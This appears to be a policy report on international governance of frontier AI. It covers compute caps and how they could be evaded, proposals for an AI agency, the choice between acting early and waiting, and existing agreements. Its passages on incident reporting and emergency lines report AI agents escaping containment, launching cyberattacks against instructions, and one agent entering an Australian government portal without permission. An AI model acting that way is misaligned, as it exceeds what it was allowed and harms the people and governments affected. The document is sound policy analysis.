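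To check the company's declaration, inspectors would ask for the copies of the model it saved during training. They would pick a few stretches between saved copies at random, repeat them in the trusted data centre, and see whether each produced the next copy. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, might have enough outside bandwidth to answer customers in text but not to join a large training run.

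The accuracy of the accounts depends on the assumption about efficiency. If the company ran its chips at 60% of their maximum speed instead of 40%, it would reach the limit after about 460 million chip-hours, and its declared run would itself be illegal. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the problems researchers still have to solve.

#### How the limit would weaken

At first, small secret sites would hardly matter. With 10,000 H100s, a cheat would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 operations. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability by two-thirds each year, the requirement would fall from 10^27 to 10^25 operations in a little over four years. A developer with 1,000 H100s could do that many in nine and a half months. Governments could lower the limit to match, but they would then be looking for sites that satellites tend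 to miss, and the rules would cover many more universities and ordinary businesses.

A cheat could also spread the training across many places. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The computers training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so limits on bandwidth might not have stopped them. These models are small, and it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. But it would still defeat the agreement if it produced a model with the abilities the limit was meant to prevent, even if the best legal models were better.

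Open-weight models make the training limit less effective even if everyone obeys it. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally, so anyone who can download a strong model avoids most of the computing needed to build one. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or get better results from an existing model by running it longer on each question. Governments could respond by restricting the release of weights and setting a separate limit for later training, as the draft treaty does, but they could do nothing about models that people had already downloaded.

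A cap would therefore work best in its first few years, while dangerous models still needed enormous data centres. It would be much weaker by the time the best tools for checking compliance were ready. That is a reason to start with inspectors and cameras, which are already available, rather than wait for perfect verification chips.

### The proposal for an international AI agency

In spring 2023 OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. Ansari describes a more developed plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield to combine an international AI agency with a treaty on advanced chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

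UN members showed less interest. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, they did not mention an agency and asked only for a proposal for a coordinating office. The idea returned in September 2026, when Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a contender to succeed Guterres wanted nuclear-style rules for AI. In November, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He said international oversight was necessary to keep humanity in control of the technology. A framework could provide much less oversight than an agency with inspectors.

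Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because AI spreads in ways that are hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, "The possibility of an AI counterpart to the IAEA assessed", 2026). This is true of finished models, and an agency that promised to control all of AI would fail. But an agency could limit itself to large clusters of chips, which do not spread the way software does.

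*Silicon Sovereigns* also found no political appetite in January 2026 for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and it argues that UN bodies are badly suited to dealing with private companies. Guterres's deadline suggests more interest than there was in January, though mainly from the UN itself. The problem with companies seems smaller, because IAEA inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear plants, and the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban inspects commercial chemical works. In both cases, governments accept the obligation and require their companies to admit inspectors.

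Enforcement is a harder problem. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone, and the United States and China both have a veto there. An AI agency would face the same limit with the two countries that matter most. It could still be useful, because if it credibly reported that one of them was cheating, the other would know when to stop keeping its own promises. Some engineers have suggested making chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew a licence. That would give an agency more power than the IAEA, which has never been able to shut down a reactor remotely. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist such controls because they would depend on the few states that make the chips.

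Help with nuclear power gave most countries a reason to accept the IAEA's inspectors. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a UN report that examined some of the main international efforts to govern AI and found that more than 100 countries belonged to none of them. Many developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about being left behind. An AI agency that only inspected would offer them little, so its founders would probably have to promise access to chips or models, and each promise would give inspectors more places to check.

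Another fair objection is that an international agency could take too long to set up. Governments were slow to create the IAEA, and it gained powers to look for undeclared sites only forty years after it opened. The United States and China could begin sooner by checking each other's largest data centres and let other countries join later. The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping bodies, because no single one could assess the science, set standards, share the benefits and protect security. With several bodies, however, governments can choose the one with the least demanding rules.

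### Models from finance, aviation and biology

Banking rules are a better model than nuclear inspection for policing criminals who rent computing power. Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Governments coordinate these rules through the Financial Action Task Force, which is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another, and a country with weak controls may find that foreign banks become reluctant to deal with it. Cloud companies could check their large customers in the same way, and share information to catch someone who splits a training run among several providers, as money launderers split payments. Ansari points out that this approach would miss people who own their chips, because they don't have to go through a cloud company.

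Bremmer and Suleyman draw on another part of finance, the Financial Stability Board, which watches for the next banking crisis. They want similar institutions to watch for AI dangers to the whole international system, and they want AI companies to sign the agreements alongside governments. This approach would suit failures that spread from one company to many, such as a fault in a model that hundreds of banks rely on. But the Financial Stability Board can only warn its members, not compel them to act.

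Aviation is a better guide to accidents and to models that escape their developers' control. A UN agency sets common standards, national regulators approve aircraft, and investigators publish the causes of crashes so that other airlines can avoid them. If AI companies had to report near misses in the same way, a laboratory in China could learn from an escape in California. More ambitious plans for governing aviation failed. Between the wars, campaigners wanted an international air force to keep the peace, but only modest oversight of civil flying survived. The comparison is weaker on detection, because a plane crash is hard to hide, while a company may be the only one to know that its model has escaped.

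The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of a treaty without inspectors. It came into force in 1975, and the Soviet Union went on to expand a huge secret weapons programme while belonging to it. But governments can also act at the point where information becomes a physical weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many already do so voluntarily, and governments could make it compulsory. Of all these measures, this best fits Cooper's fear of extremists, because they would still have to get hold of the DNA, whichever AI model they used and whoever trained it.

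## Whether rules should be agreed before a disaster

Cooper's fourth premise is that the world must not wait for a disaster before agreeing on rules. Five days before her essay appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026) as he launched the first findings of the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel warned in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

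### The case for acting early

Governments can repeal a bad rule, but some of the harms that a rule might have prevented are irreversible. For example, a company cannot recall a published model that turns out to help people make biological weapons.

Negotiation also takes years. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost 23 years after Hiroshima, and the equipment for checking compliance with an AI agreement will probably not be ready before the 2030s. Even if talks began the day after a disaster, people would live for a long time with the danger that had caused it.

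Meanwhile, opposition to rules tends to grow. The environmental lawyer Parson (2016) explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of a new technology usually come quickly and go to particular people, while the harms come later and fall on everyone. By the time the harms are obvious, companies and their customers have a lot to lose from controls. AI companies have already announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and will want to earn that money back.

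### An expected-cost example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without international rules there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster costing £2 trillion. Rules would prevent a quarter of such disasters and would cost £3 billion a year in lost business and administration. They are worth having if:

chance of disaster × damage × share prevented > cost of rules

The left side is 1% × £2,000 billion × 25%, or £5 billion a year. That is £2 billion more than the rules cost, so governments should act. A large enough change in any one number would reverse that conclusion.

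| Number | Value in the example | Rules stop being worthwhile if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster | 1% | Below 0.6% |
| Damage | £2 trillion | Below £1.2 trillion |
| Share of disasters prevented | 25% | Below 15% |
| Yearly cost of rules | £3 billion | Above £5 billion |

This leaves out the best reason to wait, which is that governments may learn to write better rules. Suppose that in five years they would know how to prevent half of all disasters for the same £3 billion. The better rules would be worth £7 billion a year after costs. Over twenty years, governments that waited would gain 15 × £7 billion, or £105 billion, while those that acted at once and never changed their rules would gain 20 × £2 billion, or £40 billion.

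So waiting is better, unless the AI industry becomes strong enough to push the chance of passing the later rules below about 38%. But governments would do best to act now and replace the rules after five years, which would gain them £115 billion. In this example, whether to act early depends largely on whether governments can change early rules later.

Economists have found similar trade-offs with more careful models. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares cutting emissions now with waiting for a better estimate of how much the planet will warm. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a sudden, irreversible change is likely. AI is harder to place because researchers are learning quickly, which favours waiting, while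 the danger is also changing quickly, which favours acting early.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, argue that companies learn about a technology by expanding it as well as by waiting. Expansion may do irreversible damage, while delay postpones the benefits. They show mathematically that a cap on the speed of expansion, which regulators adjust as they learn, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. A slower pace is more useful if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a situation in which nobody knows how productive safety research will be, and that research needs the same computing power as the development of stronger models.

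The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject calculations like the one above for AI policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, they argue, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. In the example, a yearly chance of 0.1% would make the rules worth £0.5 billion, and 10% would make them worth £50 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such calculations can't tell ministers what to do. But a government that waits also relies on assumptions about these numbers, even if unstated, and the calculation at least shows which disagreements matter.

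### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The best-known argument that the timing of controls on a technology is always a problem comes from David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University. In 1980 he argued that while a technology is new enough to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

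Chesterman (2023) applies this to AI and concludes that the question about emerging technologies is when to regulate them, not whether to. Shen (2026) thinks AI makes the dilemma worse, because it develops quickly, its workings are hard to inspect, and a failure in one system can spread to others.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of a report that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related "evidence dilemma". They warn that governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that late regulators would have lost their power, whereas the evidence dilemma includes the possibility that they never catch up because the technology changes while they study it. The report used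 evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February, two months before AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

Governments could also have many rules without knowing which ones work. UN News reports that more than 40 AI frameworks and sets of guidelines already exist, but that people rarely test whether they work.

Parson, however, examined decades of attempts to control dangerous technologies and found that early control often worked when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, a new factory process may release a pollutant that regulators already understand. Control also worked when engineers built caution into a system from the start, as in civil aviation. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. Nothing terrible happened,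 though Parson admits that this may have been luck.

Parson puts AI among the hard cases because the name covers so many activities that a rule for "AI" may cover harmless software and miss dangerous software. But several of the threats Cooper describes cause harm in familiar ways. AI-assisted hackers still use stolen passwords and unrepaired software flaws, and a terrorist still needs biological materials. Governments already know enough to write some rules against these threats. They know much less about how people might lose control of a highly capable model, so early rules on that danger are more likely to be wrong.

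Collingridge's answer was to keep several options open and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Parson adds that regulators should be able to tighten, loosen or redirect early controls as they learn, and that technical experts should have more authority to make these changes. This would make rules easier to update but move some decisions further from elected politicians. Such an arrangement would be harder between countries, because each would have to trust the others not to use revisions to gain an advantage.

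### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case against early restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to benefit from electric power because owners had to redesign whole buildings and retrain workers. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable.

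They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. In their view, such limits would require ever more intrusive enforcement as models became cheaper to train, and would leave a few companies in control. If the limits failed, perhaps because someone stole a model, society would be poorly prepared. Resilience measures such as stronger hospitals, better software repairs and screening of DNA orders would still help.

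*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) extends the argument with the example of encryption software, whose export the American government once restricted because criminals might use it. The government later withdrew the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they could have prevented much of this benefit.

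One reply is that AI will soon stop behaving like electricity. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin recursive self-improvement, building more capable AI with little or no human involvement. If so, experience with slow-spreading technologies would be a poor guide, and governments might have very little time to adapt. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also rejects the comparison, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because defenders will need AI as much as attackers do.

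Slow adoption is also weaker protection against Cooper's "malign actors" than against job losses, because a criminal can start using an AI system immediately, while a hospital may take years to adopt one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this, and their argument about misuse depends instead on defenders keeping up with attackers. In 2025 they thought that automatic searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders. By May 2026 they accepted that AI might change this, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Stanford students that defenders could no longer simply fix every flaw, according to Linford (2026) in *Altman's warning on AI bugs marks a cyber defense threshold*.

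The evidence from 2026 suggests that resilience is necessary but slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could give defenders a few extra months, which fits the lag AISI measured in open-weight models. They treat this mainly as a reason to invest in defence, but it is also a reason for some restrictions, because a few months is long enough to repair the most important software. They blame the lack of investment in resilience on poor policymaking in Washington. A policy that relies on governments to strengthen hospitals and power grids has its own single point of failure if governments are too slow to do it.

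### Treaties made before a disaster

Governments have occasionally agreed on limits before a disaster. In the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party there in 1952, so a war was easy to imagine. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries set aside the territorial dispute, banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and allowed each other's observers to inspect any station at any time. They gave up little of immediate value, since nobody was making money from the continent's minerals or needed it to defend a homeland. The treaty has held for more than sixty years, and its members later banned mining too.

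The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the moon. Both superpowers knew something of the danger, because an American nuclear test in space in 1962 had damaged satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii. But missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit, so they gave up little by agreeing to the ban. The Soviet Union still deployed a missile that could travel part of the way around the earth in orbit, which the treaty did not clearly forbid. No one has found a nuclear weapon in orbit since. In 2024, however, American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

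The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is only partly an example of agreeing rules before a disaster, because Japan had already killed Chinese civilians with plague and other diseases during the Second World War. The United States had also already given up its offensive programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969. The Soviet Union kept its programme after signing, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

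The ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent for Cooper. By 1995 American and Chinese engineers had developed portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, but armies had not begun to use them widely. The Red Cross had brought doctors and lawyers together to explain what the injuries would be like. Governments banned lasers designed to do this, but kept those that measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors. The United States cancelled a weapon it had been about to produce. The ban seems to have held in war, probably because it prohibited one cruel use and let armies keep using lasers for other purposes.

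Governments gave up the most under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, before researchers had firmly established the cause, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Manufacturers stood to lose a profitable business, but they could sell substitutes. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Some factories in China broke the rules in the 2010s, but scientists detected the CFCs in the air and emissions fell again.

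These cases show that governments can act before a disaster, but not how often they manage it, because failed attempts, like those of 1944 and 1946 to control the bomb, leave no treaty to study. Most of the successes also required governments to give up little. Frontier AI is much harder to give up than bombs in orbit, because companies and armies already want it, and it has no obvious substitute. Early agreement is more likely on a narrow use that most armies can do without, as with lasers, or on modest limits that governments can strengthen later, as with CFCs.

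### How disasters lead to good and bad law

John Kingdon, the American scholar who made the term "focusing events" well known in the 1980s, argued that such shocks rarely produce policy on their own. They open a short period in which politicians can adopt an existing proposal.

Thomas Birkland tested such ideas in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing how American politicians responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters usually got attention, but their effect on policy depended on whether organised groups were ready to use it. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, but it passed a law within 17 months of the tanker Exxon Valdez running aground in Alaska in 1989. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island was more divisive, because supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already organised and drew different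 lessons from it. AI policy has similar camps, so an AI disaster might deepen the disagreement that Cooper expects it to end.

One of the fastest successes came after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which the Soviet Union disclosed to other countries only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents. They moved so quickly partly because IAEA experts had written guidelines on the subject the year before.

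Without that preparation, legislators tend to target whatever is most visible. After several dog attacks in 1991, Britain rushed through a ban on certain types of dog, and courts spent years arguing about which animals it covered. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress later narrowed it to people who knowingly helped a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe this bill, give the response to a sudden stock market crash in 2010 as a sensible example. Automated trading was thought to have contributed to the crash, so regulators introduced new curbs, such as automatic pauses in trading. They had a specific failure to fix, and the pauses did not stop people from trading by computer.

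This research gives even cautious governments a reason to start work on rules now. If they wait for a disaster, they will probably not have time to use what they learn from it, because voters will want action within weeks. They can draft rules, test them and find out which countries object before deciding whether to adopt them.

### Rules worth having on any view

Some measures make sense whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor support early-warning systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, as do people who fear a loss of control. These measures cost little, so by the reasoning in the expected-cost example, they would be worthwhile even if the chance of disaster were small. They also produce evidence that can inform later decisions about stricter rules.

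A recent case shows why incident reporting should cross borders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics without permission. *An OpenAI agent reached Canberra as AI oversight emerges* (Linford, 2026) reports that Australia did not hear about it for months. An international rule could require a developer to alert the affected government within a day or two and to send a fuller account later. Companies would reasonably worry about revealing weaknesses to attackers and rivals, so the first report could be confidential, and publication could wait until they had fixed the problem.

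Governments also need to know whom to call in an AI emergency. The White House and the Kremlin set up a direct line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. An AI equivalent would connect national security officials with each other and with staff at AI companies who could shut down a model at any hour. If an American company's AI agent attacked a Chinese bank by accident, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by Washington. Regular exercises would test whether people answer the line, and neither side would have to reveal its models or accept inspectors.

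These measures would not stop a company from building a dangerous model. Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Security Council in September that AI agents had already escaped containment and launched cyberattacks against instructions. He added that companies admitted the risks were catastrophic but had no convincing technical solutions. Anyone who agrees with him, or expects recursive self-improvement within a few years, has reason to want limits on development as well, and to accept that the first version will contain mistakes.

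## The international rules she called for

Cooper wanted governments to agree before a disaster, but she said little about what they should agree to. In the essay, she hoped for "sufficient international consensus" on safety and guardrails. Nasz Dziennik's *Apel o globalne reguły w sprawie AI* (2026) ("Appeal for global rules on AI"), a Polish newspaper report, adds that she wanted Britain to lead and to build consensus on safety principles and standards with countries such as China and the United States.

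### What she left open

This is a modest request, because governments can reach a consensus on how to approach a subject without committing to act. Cooper did not say how much consensus would be enough. However, the nuclear agreements she cited as a model include treaties that bind the countries that joined them.

Cooper did not say whether the rules should be binding, or whether they would cover governments, including their armies and intelligence services, as well as companies. She did not specify which AI abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, she wanted to limit. She also did not say who would check that countries complied, or what would happen to those that did not.

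Some of this vagueness was probably deliberate. A minister who hopes to host a negotiation has good reason not to publish terms that the United States or China might reject before talks begin. But the vagueness also makes her proposal hard to judge. On a loose reading, she asked for something governments had already done in 2023, when both countries supported the Bletchley Declaration. Cooper knew that and still wanted more, so the important word in her request may be "standards".

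### From principles to a treaty

Suppose governments want to stop criminals from using AI to hack into hospital computer systems. The weakest agreement would be a principle, such as that developers should prevent misuse of their models. A technical standard would define how to test whether a developer has done so. It might require specialists to spend 200 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and set how many successful attempts would mean the model had failed. A reporting duty would require a developer to tell the authorities within a fixed time that somebody had used its model in an attack. Under a treaty with verification, governments would promise to keep models that failed the test off the market and to let outsiders check that they had done so.

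Legally binding agreements aren't necessarily more precise than voluntary ones. Existing agreements on AI include treaties that commit governments to vague aims, and precise tests that companies have accepted voluntarily.

#### Summit declarations

Summit declarations are among the weakest forms of international agreement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. It covers deliberate misuse and "issues of control", and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the countries only "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities, and they accept that each country's policies may differ.

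The declarations from the third and fourth AI summits, in Paris and New Delhi, contained less about danger. RUSI, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, thought the appetite for significant regulation had waned by the Paris summit in February 2025. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union backed the Paris statement, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later counted 64 signatories, including China. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), applies only to civil uses of AI.

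The United States rejoined the signatories a year later, in New Delhi. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries, including China, and two international organisations signed the New Delhi Declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* gives a later total of 91. On safety, the text published by the Council of the EU recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and says that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. The Bletchley declaration was much blunter about safety, although the models of 2023 were far less capable.

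#### Company pledges

The most precise promises have come from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would set its own threshold for when a severe risk became intolerable, test its models against that threshold, and explain how it would keep them below it. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it would not develop or release the model.

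Four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). The original 16 were supposed to publish their safety frameworks that month. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 companies that had published one. The other eight signatories included all three Chinese companies, IBM, Samsung and France's Mistral AI. The eight appear to have faced no penalty.

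The latest pledge came in December 2026, after King Charles III invited developers to Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed ten principles for a "human-centred approach". The Ditchley Foundation, the nonprofit that drafted them, has no power to enforce them.

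#### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

A second Paris text, separate from the 2025 summit statement, comes closer to what Cooper seems to have wanted. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026, four months after her essay. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included three large American ones, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but neither the American nor the Chinese government signed.

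The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for testing frontier models and to publishing results in a standard format. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, even during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

Other passages are weaker than they first appear. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those set or recognised by national authorities, so the promise means little in a country that has none. On serious incidents, they see value in better reporting and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they set no deadline for reports and give no telephone number.

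#### Scientific bodies

National AI institutes have a network that began in 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods of testing models, so it is well suited to writing standards, but it can't make companies follow them.

The UN's scientific panel has 40 experts, who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The United States voted against their appointment. The UN also holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states, which first met in Geneva in the same month as Cooper's essay. Neither body has authority over military AI. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argued that governments already had the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks. Governments do have many drafts to choose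 from, but they have not yet agreed on which parts to make compulsory.

#### Binding law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify the treaty must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to complain. Britain, the EU and the United States have signed it, but only ratification makes it binding. China has not joined. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It is also too general to specify what a developer should do about a model that can hack.

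The EU's AI Act is much more specific. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, including those that American and Chinese companies offer in the EU. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2026 the EU moved to delay other parts of the Act, on high-risk uses such as hiring, but the duties on the largest models matter more for Cooper's purposes. This Act, too, exempts military and national security uses.

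| Instrument | Members | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 29 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Companies only | Companies only | None |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 64 signatories | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 88 signatories at first, later 91 | Yes | Yes | None |
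| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments, 9 companies | Companies only | No | None |
| Network of AI institutes | 10 founding members | Yes | No | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Voted against their appointment | Yes | Advice only |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify | Signed | No | Binding, but general |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU countries | Companies selling in the EU | Companies selling in the EU | Binding, with fines |

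No agreement binds both the United States and China on frontier AI. Cooper said in July that there was none between "global powers", and that was still true in early December. Both countries have endorsed non-binding declarations, and companies from both must obey European law to serve European customers.

Another gap is the use of AI by armies and intelligence services. Hostile states were prominent among Cooper's "malign actors", but the convention, the AI Act, the Paris summit statement and the UN panel all leave out military AI, and the first two also make exceptions for national security. A government could comply with all four while its intelligence service used AI to attack neighbouring countries.

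### An attack on British hospitals

Imagine a criminal gang that a hostile government pays and protects. The gang rents access to a capable AI model, which a company runs on servers in another country, and uses the model to break into the computers of several British hospitals. Staff lose access to patient records and have to cancel operations.

#### Before the attack

Only the EU AI Act could directly force the company to act beforehand, and only if it offers the model in the EU. The company would then have to test whether the model could help with such an attack and reduce the risk. That would also help British patients, provided the company used the same safeguards for all its customers.

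If the company had signed the Seoul commitments, it should have a threshold for severe risks. But it might have set that threshold at an attack on a whole power grid, which would exclude an attack on a few hospitals. If it had signed the Paris Declaration, it should have disclosed the model's abilities and, where appropriate, helped independent testers. AISI or another institute might have found that the model was good at hacking, but could not have stopped its release. The Council of Europe convention would require governments that had ratified it to have a way of assessing such risks, but the gang's sponsor probably would not have ratified it. The summit declarations and the UN panel could have warned of the danger, but would not have required the company to act.

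The best rule for governments that sponsor cyberattacks comes from a set of norms for cyberspace that UN members, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed in 2015. Under these norms, which are not about AI, governments should not knowingly support attacks that damage critical infrastructure or knowingly let criminals launch attacks from their territory. The norms are voluntary, and governments have often ignored them.

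#### During the attack

Speed would matter most, because the fastest successful attack in AISI's hardest test took just over five hours. To cut off the gang, the NCSC would need to work out which model it was using, reach the company and persuade somebody there to close the account.

None of the AI agreements in the table clearly obliges the company to help a foreign government in those hours. The Paris Declaration comes closest, because in it developers promise to be able to shut down their models, but they do not promise to do so when another country asks. A company would be reluctant to disconnect thousands of innocent customers because of one gang.

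An emergency line would be more useful, and Wilkinson and colleagues, in a Chatham House paper (2026), proposed modelling one partly on the networks that already connect cybersecurity agencies. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, offers another model. It requires each member to have a contact point that other members can reach at any hour, for example to ask it to preserve data. Its members include Britain and the United States but not China or Russia.

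The task would be harder if the gang had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on rented computers. The developer would have no account to close, and the NCSC would have to find the company that owned the computers. In the Paris Declaration, developers acknowledge the risk from people who remove open models' safeguards, but do not say what they will do about it.

#### After the attack

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, which helps them comply with the AI Act, agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as ten days if somebody has died. But the company would report to the EU's AI Office, not to the NCSC, and it might argue that it had no duty to report harm that happened only in Britain. The Seoul commitments would not require it to report the attack. Signatories of the Paris Declaration recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale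 damage, including across borders, but they leave governments to write it. The institutes could study how the gang got past the safeguards if the company gave them the records.

These agreements contain no penalty for the government behind the gang. Britain could impose sanctions or expel diplomats, as it could before the agreements existed. If it complained to the Security Council, a permanent member could veto any action.

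A stronger agreement might not close this gap either. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says neither country is likely to give up its own use of AI for cyberattacks. A government that wants to keep such tools may prefer rules that apply to criminals but not to its own hackers. However, a state-backed gang is somewhere between criminals and government hackers, and its sponsor can deny knowing about the attack.

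Three narrow duties for AI companies would help more than another declaration. Companies would have to check the identity of customers who use their models for advanced hacking work, which some security testers do legitimately. They would also have to cut off a suspected attacker within hours of a request from a recognised foreign agency, and keep the records investigators need. Governments could agree on these duties without settling how anyone should build a frontier model. But the duties would do little about open-weight models, and somebody would have to stop governments from using cutoff requests to silence critics or harass foreign companies.

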